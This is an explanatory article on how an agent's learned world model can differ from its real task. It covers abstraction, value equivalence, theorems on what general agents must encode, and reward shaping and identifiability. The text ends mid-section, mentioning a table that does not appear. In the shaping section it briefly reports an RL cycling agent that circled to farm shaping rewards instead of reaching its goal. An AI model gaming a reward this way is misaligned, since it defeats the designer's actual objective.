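# Learned world models that differ from the task: why the actions and rewards an agent plans with need not be the real ones

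## World models, planning, and what it means for a model to match its task

A world model is a part of an artificial agent that learns from data to predict what will follow from an action. The agent can use it to predict where a course of action will lead before taking it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds. Sutton's Dyna programs turned this idea into an algorithm in 1990. In a navigation task, a Dyna agent learned by trial and error, built a model of its surroundings, and planned routes with that model while the model was still changing.

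Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the term's use for everything from video generators to robot planners, and proposes defining a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. Compression normally leaves something out, and a model can also get things wrong, so whether it works and whether it is true are separate questions. An agent can choose well with a model whose states, actions, transitions and rewards differ from those of the real decision problem, here called the task.

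### The task and the value of a choice

The usual mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

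A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), which gives the agent a slight reason to reach it sooner.

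Nobody has to add up infinitely many future rewards to find a value, because value obeys a recursion. The value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states. If the policy is random, the right-hand side is averaged over the policy's actions. To find the best policy, a planner takes the action that makes the right-hand side largest. Applying this formula once to a current guess at the values is called a Bellman update. With a discount γ below 1, repeated updates of every state make any initial guess converge to the true values, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

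A corridor in Murphy's book shows how this works. It is a vertical line of three ordinary squares, with a dead end at the top and a goal at the bottom that gives a reward of 1 on entry. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every value starts at zero. After one round of updates, the square next to the goal has value 1. After two rounds the middle square has value 0.9, and after three the far square has 0.81. Each round spreads the goal's effect one square further back, and the best action everywhere is to move towards the larger number.

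The formula uses a model only for the immediate reward and the average value of the next states. A model could be wrong about much else without changing the planner's result.

### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also learn to act without a model. Model-free methods adjust a policy, or estimates of value, directly from what happened when the agent acted. Their weakness is that they need a lot of experience. Murphy cites an OpenAI robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An agent with a learned model learns more from each real step because it can also practice in the model.

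Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) write in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model gives an agent "reversible access", which means the planner can return to the same state as often as needed and predict the result of each action. In the real world, the agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Some agents plan each time they act. They search over imagined futures, take the first action of the best one, and then plan again. Others use imagined futures to train a policy, which then chooses actions without a search.

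The planner usually works with rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps where each prediction the model makes becomes the input for its next one. Small errors can therefore accumulate, and Moerland and colleagues warn that a model with good one-step predictions may still diverge from the true dynamics over many steps. Frequent replanning from fresh observations limits the damage, but *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran et al., 2017) calls it only a partial solution.

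Most agents do not see the state of the task. They get observations, such as camera images, and a network called an encoder turns these into a latent state, a vector of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Some systems also have a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. The planner therefore works on an internal planning problem, whose states, actions, transitions and rewards are not guaranteed to match the task's.

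Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Murphy points out that a model with limited capacity that learns to predict images may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and leave little for a small moving object on which the whole task depends. Designers who want good decisions have a reason to train the model on rewards or values instead, and to accept that it will predict the background poorly.

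### Four places where a model can differ

A learned model can merge the task's states or invent new ones. It merges states when its encoder gives two different situations the same latent state. This is harmless if the two states are bisimilar, meaning that every action leads to the same rewards and transitions in both. Merging can be harmful when the states call for different actions, as may happen when similar images of a door come from different places in a building. A model can invent states by averaging. Moerland and colleagues note that a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error on a random process learns to predict the average outcome. If a ball at a fork rolls left half the time and right half the time, the network predicts that it will be in the middle, where the ball never goes.

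The model's actions need not be the agent's real controls. A robot's controls are motor commands, but its planner may choose among "options", routines that each have starting conditions, a policy and a stopping rule. A planner can also use latent actions, learned codes for what changed between two observations, which need not correspond to any command the robot can issue. Even a model that takes real commands as input may predict the wrong movement for them. *WorldSimProbe* (2026), a set of tests for models of robot manipulation, separates this fault from bad physics by checking whether the robot in the generated rollout moves as commanded and, separately, whether the objects respond as that movement would make them. If the command is to reach right, but the imagined arm reaches left and knocks over a cup in a physically plausible way, the model fails the first check and passes the second.

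The most familiar fault is a false transition, where the model predicts the wrong outcome for an action or gives the wrong odds. This can happen because the agent has too little data about that part of the task, the network is too small to represent it, or the world has changed since the data was collected. Search makes the shortage of data worse, because it can reach imagined situations that no real experience covers.

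Rewards can be false in the same way: too large, too small, or attached to the wrong event. They can also be a by-product of training that was never compared with the task's rewards. In *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016), the planner's rewards and transitions are "not necessarily the true" ones, though the best plan under them can still suit the task.

These faults can occur together, and they can cancel each other out. An action that skips three real steps will look like a false transition to anyone who expects one step at a time. Whether it is a fault depends on how the model is supposed to relate to the task.

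### Copy, abstraction, or just useful

The most demanding relation is an exact copy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition for latent models of deterministic environments, and call a model that satisfies it faithful. Write r(s) for the latent state that stands for the real state s, f for the true dynamics and f̂ for the learned ones. The model is faithful if two conditions hold:

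- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action. Encoding and then predicting gives the same answer as letting the world move and then encoding.
- r never gives two different states the same latent state, so no information about the state is lost.

Such a model is a copy up to a change of labels, so the numbers inside it can look nothing like physical quantities. The definition omits reward so that one model can serve many tasks. A planner with a faithful model therefore still needs the right rewards.

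An abstraction drops the second condition. It omits detail but keeps structure. It may merge states as long as each merged state has the same rewards, and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities, as the real states inside it. Formally, this is a homomorphism of Markov decision processes. A floor plan that leaves out the colour of the walls is an abstraction if colour affects neither where a corridor goes nor how long it takes to walk down. The plan is incomplete but correct, and the best route on it is a best route in the building.

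A model that only has to be useful for choosing actions can meet a much weaker requirement. The option it ranks highest must be a good one in the task, but the reasons behind the ranking can be wrong. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a method for steering robots, relies on roughly this requirement. It predicts the outcomes of several candidate action sequences, scores those outcomes and picks among the candidates. The scores must order the candidates consistently, but they need not be calibrated predictions of reward, because doubling every score or adding 50 to each would not change the choice.

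A copy with the right rewards is also an abstraction that drops nothing, and an abstraction in the strict sense is useful for choosing actions. But an abstraction need not be a copy, and a model can be useful for choosing actions without being a strict abstraction. Value-equivalent models fall in between, since they give the same Bellman updates as the task, but only for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

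Unlike the other two relations, usefulness holds only for particular choices in particular circumstances. A model that is partly false can therefore stop being useful even though the false part has not changed.

### The locked door

For example, an agent at a junction might choose between two routes that are short enough to ignore discounting. In the task, the left route takes three steps with a reward of −1 each, for a total of −3. The right route ends at a locked door and gives a total of −100. The agent's learned model treats the left route as a single jump with a reward of −2. In the model, the door on the right is open, so the agent passes through and receives a total of −10.

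Then repairs on the left route raise its cost to 15, and the agent's model registers the new cost correctly.

| | Left route costs | Right route costs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, before repairs | 3 | 100 | left |
| Model, before repairs | 2 | 10 | left |
| Task, after repairs | 15 | 100 | left |
| Model, after repairs | 15 | 10 | right |

This model has all four mismatches. It lacks states for the intermediate points of the left route and includes an invented state in which the agent stands on the far side of the door. The jump is not one of the agent's controls. The transition through the door is false, and both costs were wrong before the repairs.

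The door error is more serious than the jump error. The jump would have been a sound summary of the left route if its cost had been 3, and even at 2 the discrepancy is too small to affect this decision. The model underrated the door's cost by the same 90 before the repairs, but the agent still chose correctly then because the left route had an even lower cost in the model.

Suppose the left route has the same cost, c, in both the task and the model. When c is below 10, the agent correctly goes left. When c is between 10 and 100, it wrongly goes to the door, which costs 100 − c more than going left. After the repairs, c is 15, so the difference is 85. An observer who tested the agent only with c below 10 would record perfect scores and learn nothing about the door.

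The repairs also made the model more accurate, correcting an error of 1 in its estimate for the left route, but the agent's choice got worse. Making one part of a model accurate does not reliably improve decisions while another part is false, because the agent chooses by comparing the two. Replanning at the next step would not help either if the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it commits to the right-hand route.

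Experience could have corrected the model earlier only if the agent had tried the door, and an agent that always takes the route that looks better has no reason to try it. Two mazes from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, reproduced in the university course handout *Worksheet 9* (2019), show how much correction depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates a route. In the blocking maze, a barrier shifts after 1,000 steps. The notes to IntroRL, a code package based on the textbook, explain that the shortest route closes and a longer one opens. The agent's old model now overestimates the closed route, so the agent walks into the barrier and discovers the error. In the shortcut maze, a better route opens after 3,000 steps and the old route stays usable. The model now underestimates a part of the maze that the agent no longer visits. The textbook's ordinary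 Dyna agent never found the shortcut, but a variant with a bonus for trying long-neglected actions did. The locked door combines the two cases. The model overestimates the route through the door, and the agent would discover this by going there, but until the repairs the left route looks better, so the agent never goes.

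## Proofs about how much of a task a model must match

The agent at the locked door chose well only as long as the left route stayed easy. Proofs can go further than this example by showing that some mismatches leave the best choice unchanged in every case that meets the proof's assumptions. The oldest of these proofs concern models that shrink a task by treating several of its states as one.

### Merging states

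*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, published by Thomas Dean and Robert Givan in 1997, gives an algorithm that sorts states into blocks so that, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given block. If the states in a block also have the same rewards, they are bisimilar, and a planner can treat the block as one state. A solution to the smaller problem then solves the original. Bisimulation also preserves the Markov property, as *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes.

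Bisimulation merges states only if each action has the same effect in all of them. A homomorphism drops this requirement by allowing actions to be relabelled in each state. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* gives the example of a square grid that is symmetric about its diagonal and has no smaller equivalent without relabelling. Going east from cell A is equivalent to going north from its mirror image, cell B, because each brings the agent one step closer to the goal. A homomorphism folds the grid along the diagonal and merges A with B. In the merged cell, "east" means east if the agent is actually in A and north if it is in B.

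Formally, a homomorphism consists of a map f from real states to model states and, for each real state s, a map g_s from real actions to model actions. Two conditions must hold for every state and action:

- P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) is the sum of P(s″ | s, a) over all the real states s″ that f merges with s′.
- R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

The planner solves the folded problem and then "lifts" the solution, translating each model action into a real action for the agent's current state. Lifting an optimal policy for the model gives an optimal policy for the task. An observer who saw "east" in the plan but didn't have the translation would wrongly expect an agent in B to go east.

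Exact matches are rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstractions don't help in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. Ravindran and Barto's approximate homomorphisms avoid this problem by giving each merged state the average behaviour of its members. In one of their examples, a map with four nearly symmetric quadrants folds into a single quadrant. A cell that is open in two quadrants and blocked in the other two becomes a cell the agent can enter with probability one half. On the real map, every move either always works or always fails.

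The lifted policy may now fall short of the best one. Ravindran and Barto prove that the loss of value in any state is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (K_r + γ/(1 − γ) · D · K_p/2)

Here K_r is the largest error in a reward, K_p is the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any one action, and D is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the model. Suppose that going east works with probability 0.9 and going north with probability 0.8, and the model uses 0.85 for both. The chance of moving and the chance of staying put are each wrong by 0.05, so K_p is 0.1. If the rewards are exact and run from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 9 in a problem where no state can be worth more than 10.

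That bound guarantees almost nothing, but the actual loss may be zero. Ravindran and Barto note that a planner can still recover the best policy from an approximate model, because its choices depend only on the order of the actions' values. Both the bound and the simulation lemma, a similar result for inaccurate models in general, cover the worst case.

### Preserving less on purpose

Another way to merge more states is to preserve less about them. Ignoring irrelevant information usually makes planning faster, as Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (an MDP is a Markov decision process). Their 2006 paper *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* orders five conditions for merging states by strictness. Several of these use an action's Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

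| Condition | What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the merged model optimal in the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards, and odds of reaching each merged state, for every action | Yes |
| Q^π-irrelevance | The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| a*-irrelevance | A best action and its value | Yes |
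| π*-irrelevance | A best action | Not always |

Each condition is weaker than the one above it and so allows more states to be merged. The weakest, π*-irrelevance, can fail when the agent plans with the merged model. For example, the best action in each of two rooms might be to open a drawer, which holds a reward of 8 in one room and nothing in the other. Because the best action is the same, a π*-irrelevance abstraction may merge the rooms, and with equal weights the merged room is worth 4. An agent outside can walk to the room with the full drawer or take a sure reward of 6. Planning with the merged model, it takes the 6 and gets 2 less than it could have. The merged model preserves the best action inside each room but not the values the agent needs to decide whether to go there.

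These conditions apply to models that merge states. A learned model may instead keep all the states separate but predict the wrong next state, and that case needs a different kind of proof.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) compares a model with its task only through Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, T_π v is the Bellman update of v under π in the task, and T̃_π v is the same update computed with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the task for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy in Π and every function in V. The definition does not directly require the model to predict the right next state.

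For example, suppose that the task and the model have the same rewards and that future rewards are not discounted. In the task, an action always leads to state X, which is worth 5. In the model, the same action is equally likely to lead to Y, worth 0, or Z, worth 10. Both updates equal the immediate reward plus 5, so a planner using these values gets the same result from either.

Now suppose Z's reward drops, so that Z is worth only 2. The model's figure falls to 1, but the true figure is still 5, because the real action never leads to Z. If a second action offers a sure 3, the agent now takes it and gets 3 instead of 5, even though the error in the model's transitions hasn't changed.

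The original values are compatible with a family of models in which the agent moves to Y and to Z with the same probability q, and to X the rest of the time. Adding the new values to V leaves only q = 0, the true transition. The set of equivalent models shrinks as V and Π grow because each pair of a policy and a function adds equations that the model must satisfy. Added equations can only rule models out, and the true model satisfies them all. An added function makes no difference if it is a weighted sum of functions already in V.

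Grimm and colleagues also calculate how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. A task with |S| states and |A| actions has one list of |S| probabilities for each pair of state and action. Each list must sum to 1, so the transitions have (|S| − 1)|S||A| free dimensions in all. If Π contains m independent policies and V contains k independent functions, the dimension of the set of value-equivalent transitions is at most

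|S|(|S||A| − mk)

With 10 states and 4 actions, a model starts with 360 free dimensions. Four independent policies and three value functions give a bound of 10 × (40 − 12) = 280, so a model that gets all of those updates exactly right can still be wrong in up to 280 independent ways. The true number can be lower, because the bound ignores the rule that each list sums to 1. If no weighted sum of the three functions is the same in every state, a direct count gives at most 240.

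Four independent policies and ten independent functions bring the bound to zero, so only the true transitions remain. With one policy and ten functions, the bound is 300. The updates then give no information about actions the policy never takes, and only an average over actions it chooses among at random.

This freedom is useful when a model is too small to represent the whole task. Grimm and colleagues collected experience with a random policy and used it to train models of limited capacity, either to predict transitions as accurately as possible or to match Bellman updates. They then planned with each model and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. In a grid of four rooms and a ball-catching game, the models trained to match Bellman updates, called value-equivalent models, did better throughout, especially when capacity was most limited. Value-equivalent neural networks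 also did better at balancing a pole on a cart. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle helps to explain the success of Value Iteration Networks and of MuZero, an agent that plays games with a learned model. But their experiments used the same rewards for training and testing, so they could not show the kind of failure that occurs when Z changes value.

### Matching only the values of policies

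If Π contains every policy and V every function, value equivalence requires a perfect model, which is more than a planner needs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a weaker relation that compares only the result of repeating the Bellman update forever. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the task, from every state.

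A model that matches the values of all deterministic policies is provably sufficient for optimal planning. A finite task always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every deterministic policy has the same value in the model as in the task, the best one in the model is therefore also optimal in the task. The model may still give the wrong values for policies that choose actions at random.

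Leaving out one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may assign it too low a value, and the planner will then choose a worse one. The condition is demanding because even a task with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, just over a million. In practice an agent can enforce the match only for the policies it has learned about, so the proof describes an ideal that training may approach.

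Even when a model must match the values of all policies, many different models usually can. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, doesn't affect any values, the model can give that part any dynamics. The model's rewards can also be wrong, as long as its transitions compensate for the errors. But if the task's rewards change, the policies' values change too, and a model that matched the old values may not match the new ones.

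### What an agent with many goals must have learned

An agent that can pursue many goals has to cope with changes like this all the time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what such an agent must have learned. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this question back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the 1970 proof shows only that a good regulator acts deterministically, so a rule that takes the same action in every state would count as a model.

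Their own theorem applies to a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals rather than a reward function. A goal might be to reach a state at the next step or to reach it eventually. It can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer.

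The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. When n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

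|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, it is 0.021 at depth 51, about twice the probability, so an agent can meet the conditions without learning that the event is possible.

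The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. To find out how often action a in state s leads to s′, the questioner sets a goal with two alternatives. The agent must try the action 100 times, returning to s in between, and have it lead to s′ either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one alternative. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 29 and switches to "at most k" at k = 30, so the questioner can estimate the probability from the switching point. An imperfect agent may pick the wrong side when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise. The proof requires low failure rates only on a small set of such bets.

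A second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, which are optimal only for goals that they must reach immediately after their first action. The policy of such an agent puts no useful limit on any transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted agent whose choices remain optimal whatever value a transition probability takes. Good performance at single steps therefore does not require a world model in their sense.

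They also tested the method on agents that the theorem doesn't cover. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's worst-case condition. The method still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

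### Why both sets of proofs can be right

A model can have hundreds of errors and still satisfy value equivalence, but it can have almost none under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem's agent must serve more goals. Each new goal changes the values of the states, just as the lower value of Z did, and rules out more false models.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, make this connection exact for agents that learn Q-values. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, the value of a cell depends on its distance from the exit. The Q-values therefore show whether an action brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to. For tasks with random outcomes, they prove that having as many goals as states is enough to determine the transitions, for almost any choice of rewards. Fewer goals are enough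 if each action has only a few possible results. When an action can lead to any of three known states, two goals are enough, which is why the old and new values of Z together were enough to show that the model was false.

More policies cannot always replace more goals. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct tasks whose transitions remain ambiguous for any single reward function, even given the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors. In deterministic tasks, however, one reward function is almost always enough, because two states rarely have exactly the same value. In the earlier example, an observer who knew that the action had only one possible outcome could reject the even-odds model, since only X is worth 5.

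Letcher and colleagues also built an extraction method, P-learning, which adjusts a candidate model until it reproduces the agent's Q-values. They tried it on an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, although the agent had trained only on positions.

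In another test, a simulated car had to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on positions and another on velocities, and the models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The shared error could also have come from the extraction method, which was the same for both agents.

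### Replies to the theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses deterministically from the current state and goal, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some goal once the goals are deep enough. This can happen when small failures compound. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each sub-goal achieves 37% of the best possible rate over 100 sub-goals and less than 1% over 500.

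The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds at any fixed depth, but this example limits how tight its error bound can be. If the agent does no worse on any other goal, the bound for a transition with probability 0.5 never drops below about 0.12. Increasing the depth tightens the bound up to about 100 sub-goals, after which the rising failure rate loosens it.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. At depth 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, against 5.31% under the earlier bound. They also tested the method in a maze with 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects were a pen and paper at uncertified transitions. The certifier must already know the true transition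 probability, or have a good estimate of it, so the method can check what an agent knows about a familiar environment but cannot use the agent to learn about an unfamiliar one.

They also prove that where an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks competent. So we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent plans well with a false model or badly with a true one.

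*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see the full state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler goals with only two alternatives each are enough.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for hidden states is odd. It covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Because the goals have no time limit, moving at random after the opening bet is optimal. If the goals instead refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Many real agents are closer to this case, because their training rewards what shows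 up in their observations.

### Recoverable does not mean readable

Richens and colleagues recover the transitions from an agent's choices, without looking inside it. They state that this proves that the policy encodes a world model, but does not show whether the agent uses one to plan. For example, an agent could be just an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history up to some length. Its choices among enough bets would reveal accurate transition probabilities, even though the table contains no predictions and no simulator.

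The method also does not recover the agent's own beliefs about the world. Richens and colleagues show that it would under a different assumption, that the agent has an internal model and acts almost optimally according to it. But this assumes that the model exists, so the proof can no longer count as evidence that it does.

The theorem therefore allows the planner's internal planning problem to look nothing like the task. The planner might work in a folded grid, where actions mean different things in different places, while the rest of the agent translates its plans into good moves. Someone could work out the true transitions by observing the agent's choices across enough queries, but would get them wrong by reading the planner's model directly and taking "east" to mean east.

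## What a reward inside a model says about an agent's goal

An observer can misread the rewards in a planner's model as easily as its actions, because those rewards need not match the agent's goal. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a planner such as a Value Iteration Network can use rewards that look nothing like the task's and still make the best choices in the task.

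### Shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can lead the agent to collect the extra rewards instead of pursuing the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards its goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

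Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the reward r for moving from s to s′ becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses that potential when it leaves. Without discounting, the extra rewards around a full circle add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by riding in circles.

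Suppose an agent moves from A to B to a goal, where the episode ends, and rewards are not discounted. The true reward is 0 for the first move and 10 for the second. The potential Φ is 6 at B and 0 at every other state. With shaping, the first move earns 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. The total is still 10, but someone who read the shaped rewards would wrongly conclude that the agent values B, and values it more than the goal.

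Now suppose that A also has a side exit, which ends the episode with a reward of 3. Shaping leaves that reward at 3, so going through B is better by 7 under either set of rewards. The general rule is that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

We can prove this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, which gives the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The rule holds for the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the potential must be 0 wherever the episode ends, because the agent gains that state's potential on entering and never leaves to lose it again.

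Shaping can make the goal's reward disappear. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both 10, the true value of each state under the best policy, both moves along the chain earn 0 and the side exit earns −7. An observer would find a penalty for leaving early and no sign of a goal. Klassen points out that this choice of potential would make learning easy. It would also make planning easy, because the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead.

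An agent can get the effect of the extra reward without storing it as a reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the extra reward. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behavior is indistinguishable.

### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

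Ng and colleagues proved that shaping and multiplying by a positive constant are the only reward changes that are safe without further assumptions about the task. If the transitions are known and fixed, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

For an agent that always acts optimally, the freedom is very large. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state. Then choose any rewards R that satisfy

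E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and only for those. The best actions are then still the best. In the chain, the side exit could pay 3, 9 or −1,000, and an optimal agent would still go to B.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that always picks the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β at 0.5, it would take a side exit worth 3 about 3% of the time and one worth 9 about 38% of the time. An observer who knew β could calculate the difference in value from these frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the rewards leave this agent's behaviour unchanged: shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without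 changing the average.

For example, an action might lead to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for the red room and nothing for the blue, and another does the reverse. The average is 2 in both cases, so an agent with either function prefers this action to a sure reward of 1. If the probability of the red room rises to 0.9, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4, and only the agent rewarded for the red room still takes the action.

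Even a tiny change in the transitions can have this effect. Rewards of −498 for the red room and 502 for the blue also average 2 at even odds. If the red room's probability rises to 0.51, the average falls to −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transitions have changed, redistribution can produce any average reward under the new transitions. A reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment is therefore not guaranteed to be correct in another, however similar.

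Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how much two reward functions differ. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all policies in the same order, which happens exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. If the transitions change in even one state, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment.

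These results assume that a reward can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible. But the shaping term must then be an average over next states, so if the transitions change, a shaped reward computed under the old transitions may no longer be a shaped version of the true reward.

The same dependence on transitions can also help an observer work out an agent's reward function. Observing the agent in several environments rules out reward functions that would fit its behaviour in only one of them, just as extra goals ruled out false transitions in the proofs of Letcher and colleagues.

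### Planning better with the wrong rewards

An agent that plans poorly can also earn more true reward by planning with an internal reward instead of the true one. Suppose an agent at A looks only one step ahead. With the true rewards, it compares 0 for moving to B with 3 for the side exit, and leaves with 3. With the shaped rewards, it compares 6 with 3, moves to B, and later earns a true reward of 10.

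Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of an internal reward into an optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed an evolutionary version, in which a good internal reward is one that leads to evolutionary success across environments. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applies the idea to a designer building a single agent:

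R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h) | the agent uses R]

Here h is the history of what the agent sees and does, U(h) is the designer's total reward for that history, and 𝓡 is the set of internal rewards under consideration. The agent is guided by an internal reward R from this set, but its success is measured by the designer's reward. If 𝓡 includes the designer's reward, the best internal reward can never do worse than the designer's. It can do better if the agent has a limitation such as a short planning horizon or a poor model. For example, a penalty for entering places that the agent's model predicts badly might help.

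In one of Sorg's experiments, a model-free learner lived in a small grid with worms and fish. A worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish was worth 1, but the agent could catch a fish only by carrying an uneaten worm to it. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that lived almost entirely on worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it produced one that fished, because the agent had enough time to learn how. The designer valued a fish at 25 worms in both cases, but an observer comparing the two agents might conclude that their designers wanted different things.

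*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) tested learned internal rewards on 25 Atari games. The agent used a game emulator as its model, so its transitions were correct. Before each move it searched 100 imagined futures, each 100 frames long. A neural network looked at the last four screens and added a bonus or penalty to the reward for each action in the search. Guo and colleagues trained only this network, with the aim of increasing the reward that the agent earned in actual play.

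The bonuses significantly improved the average score in 18 of the 25 games. Computing them made each decision take about 300 milliseconds instead of 200, so Guo and colleagues also tested the ordinary search with extra time, looking either twice as far ahead or at twice as many futures. The search with bonuses still scored higher than the better of these two in 15 of the 18 games. The table shows average scores over 20 games of each kind.

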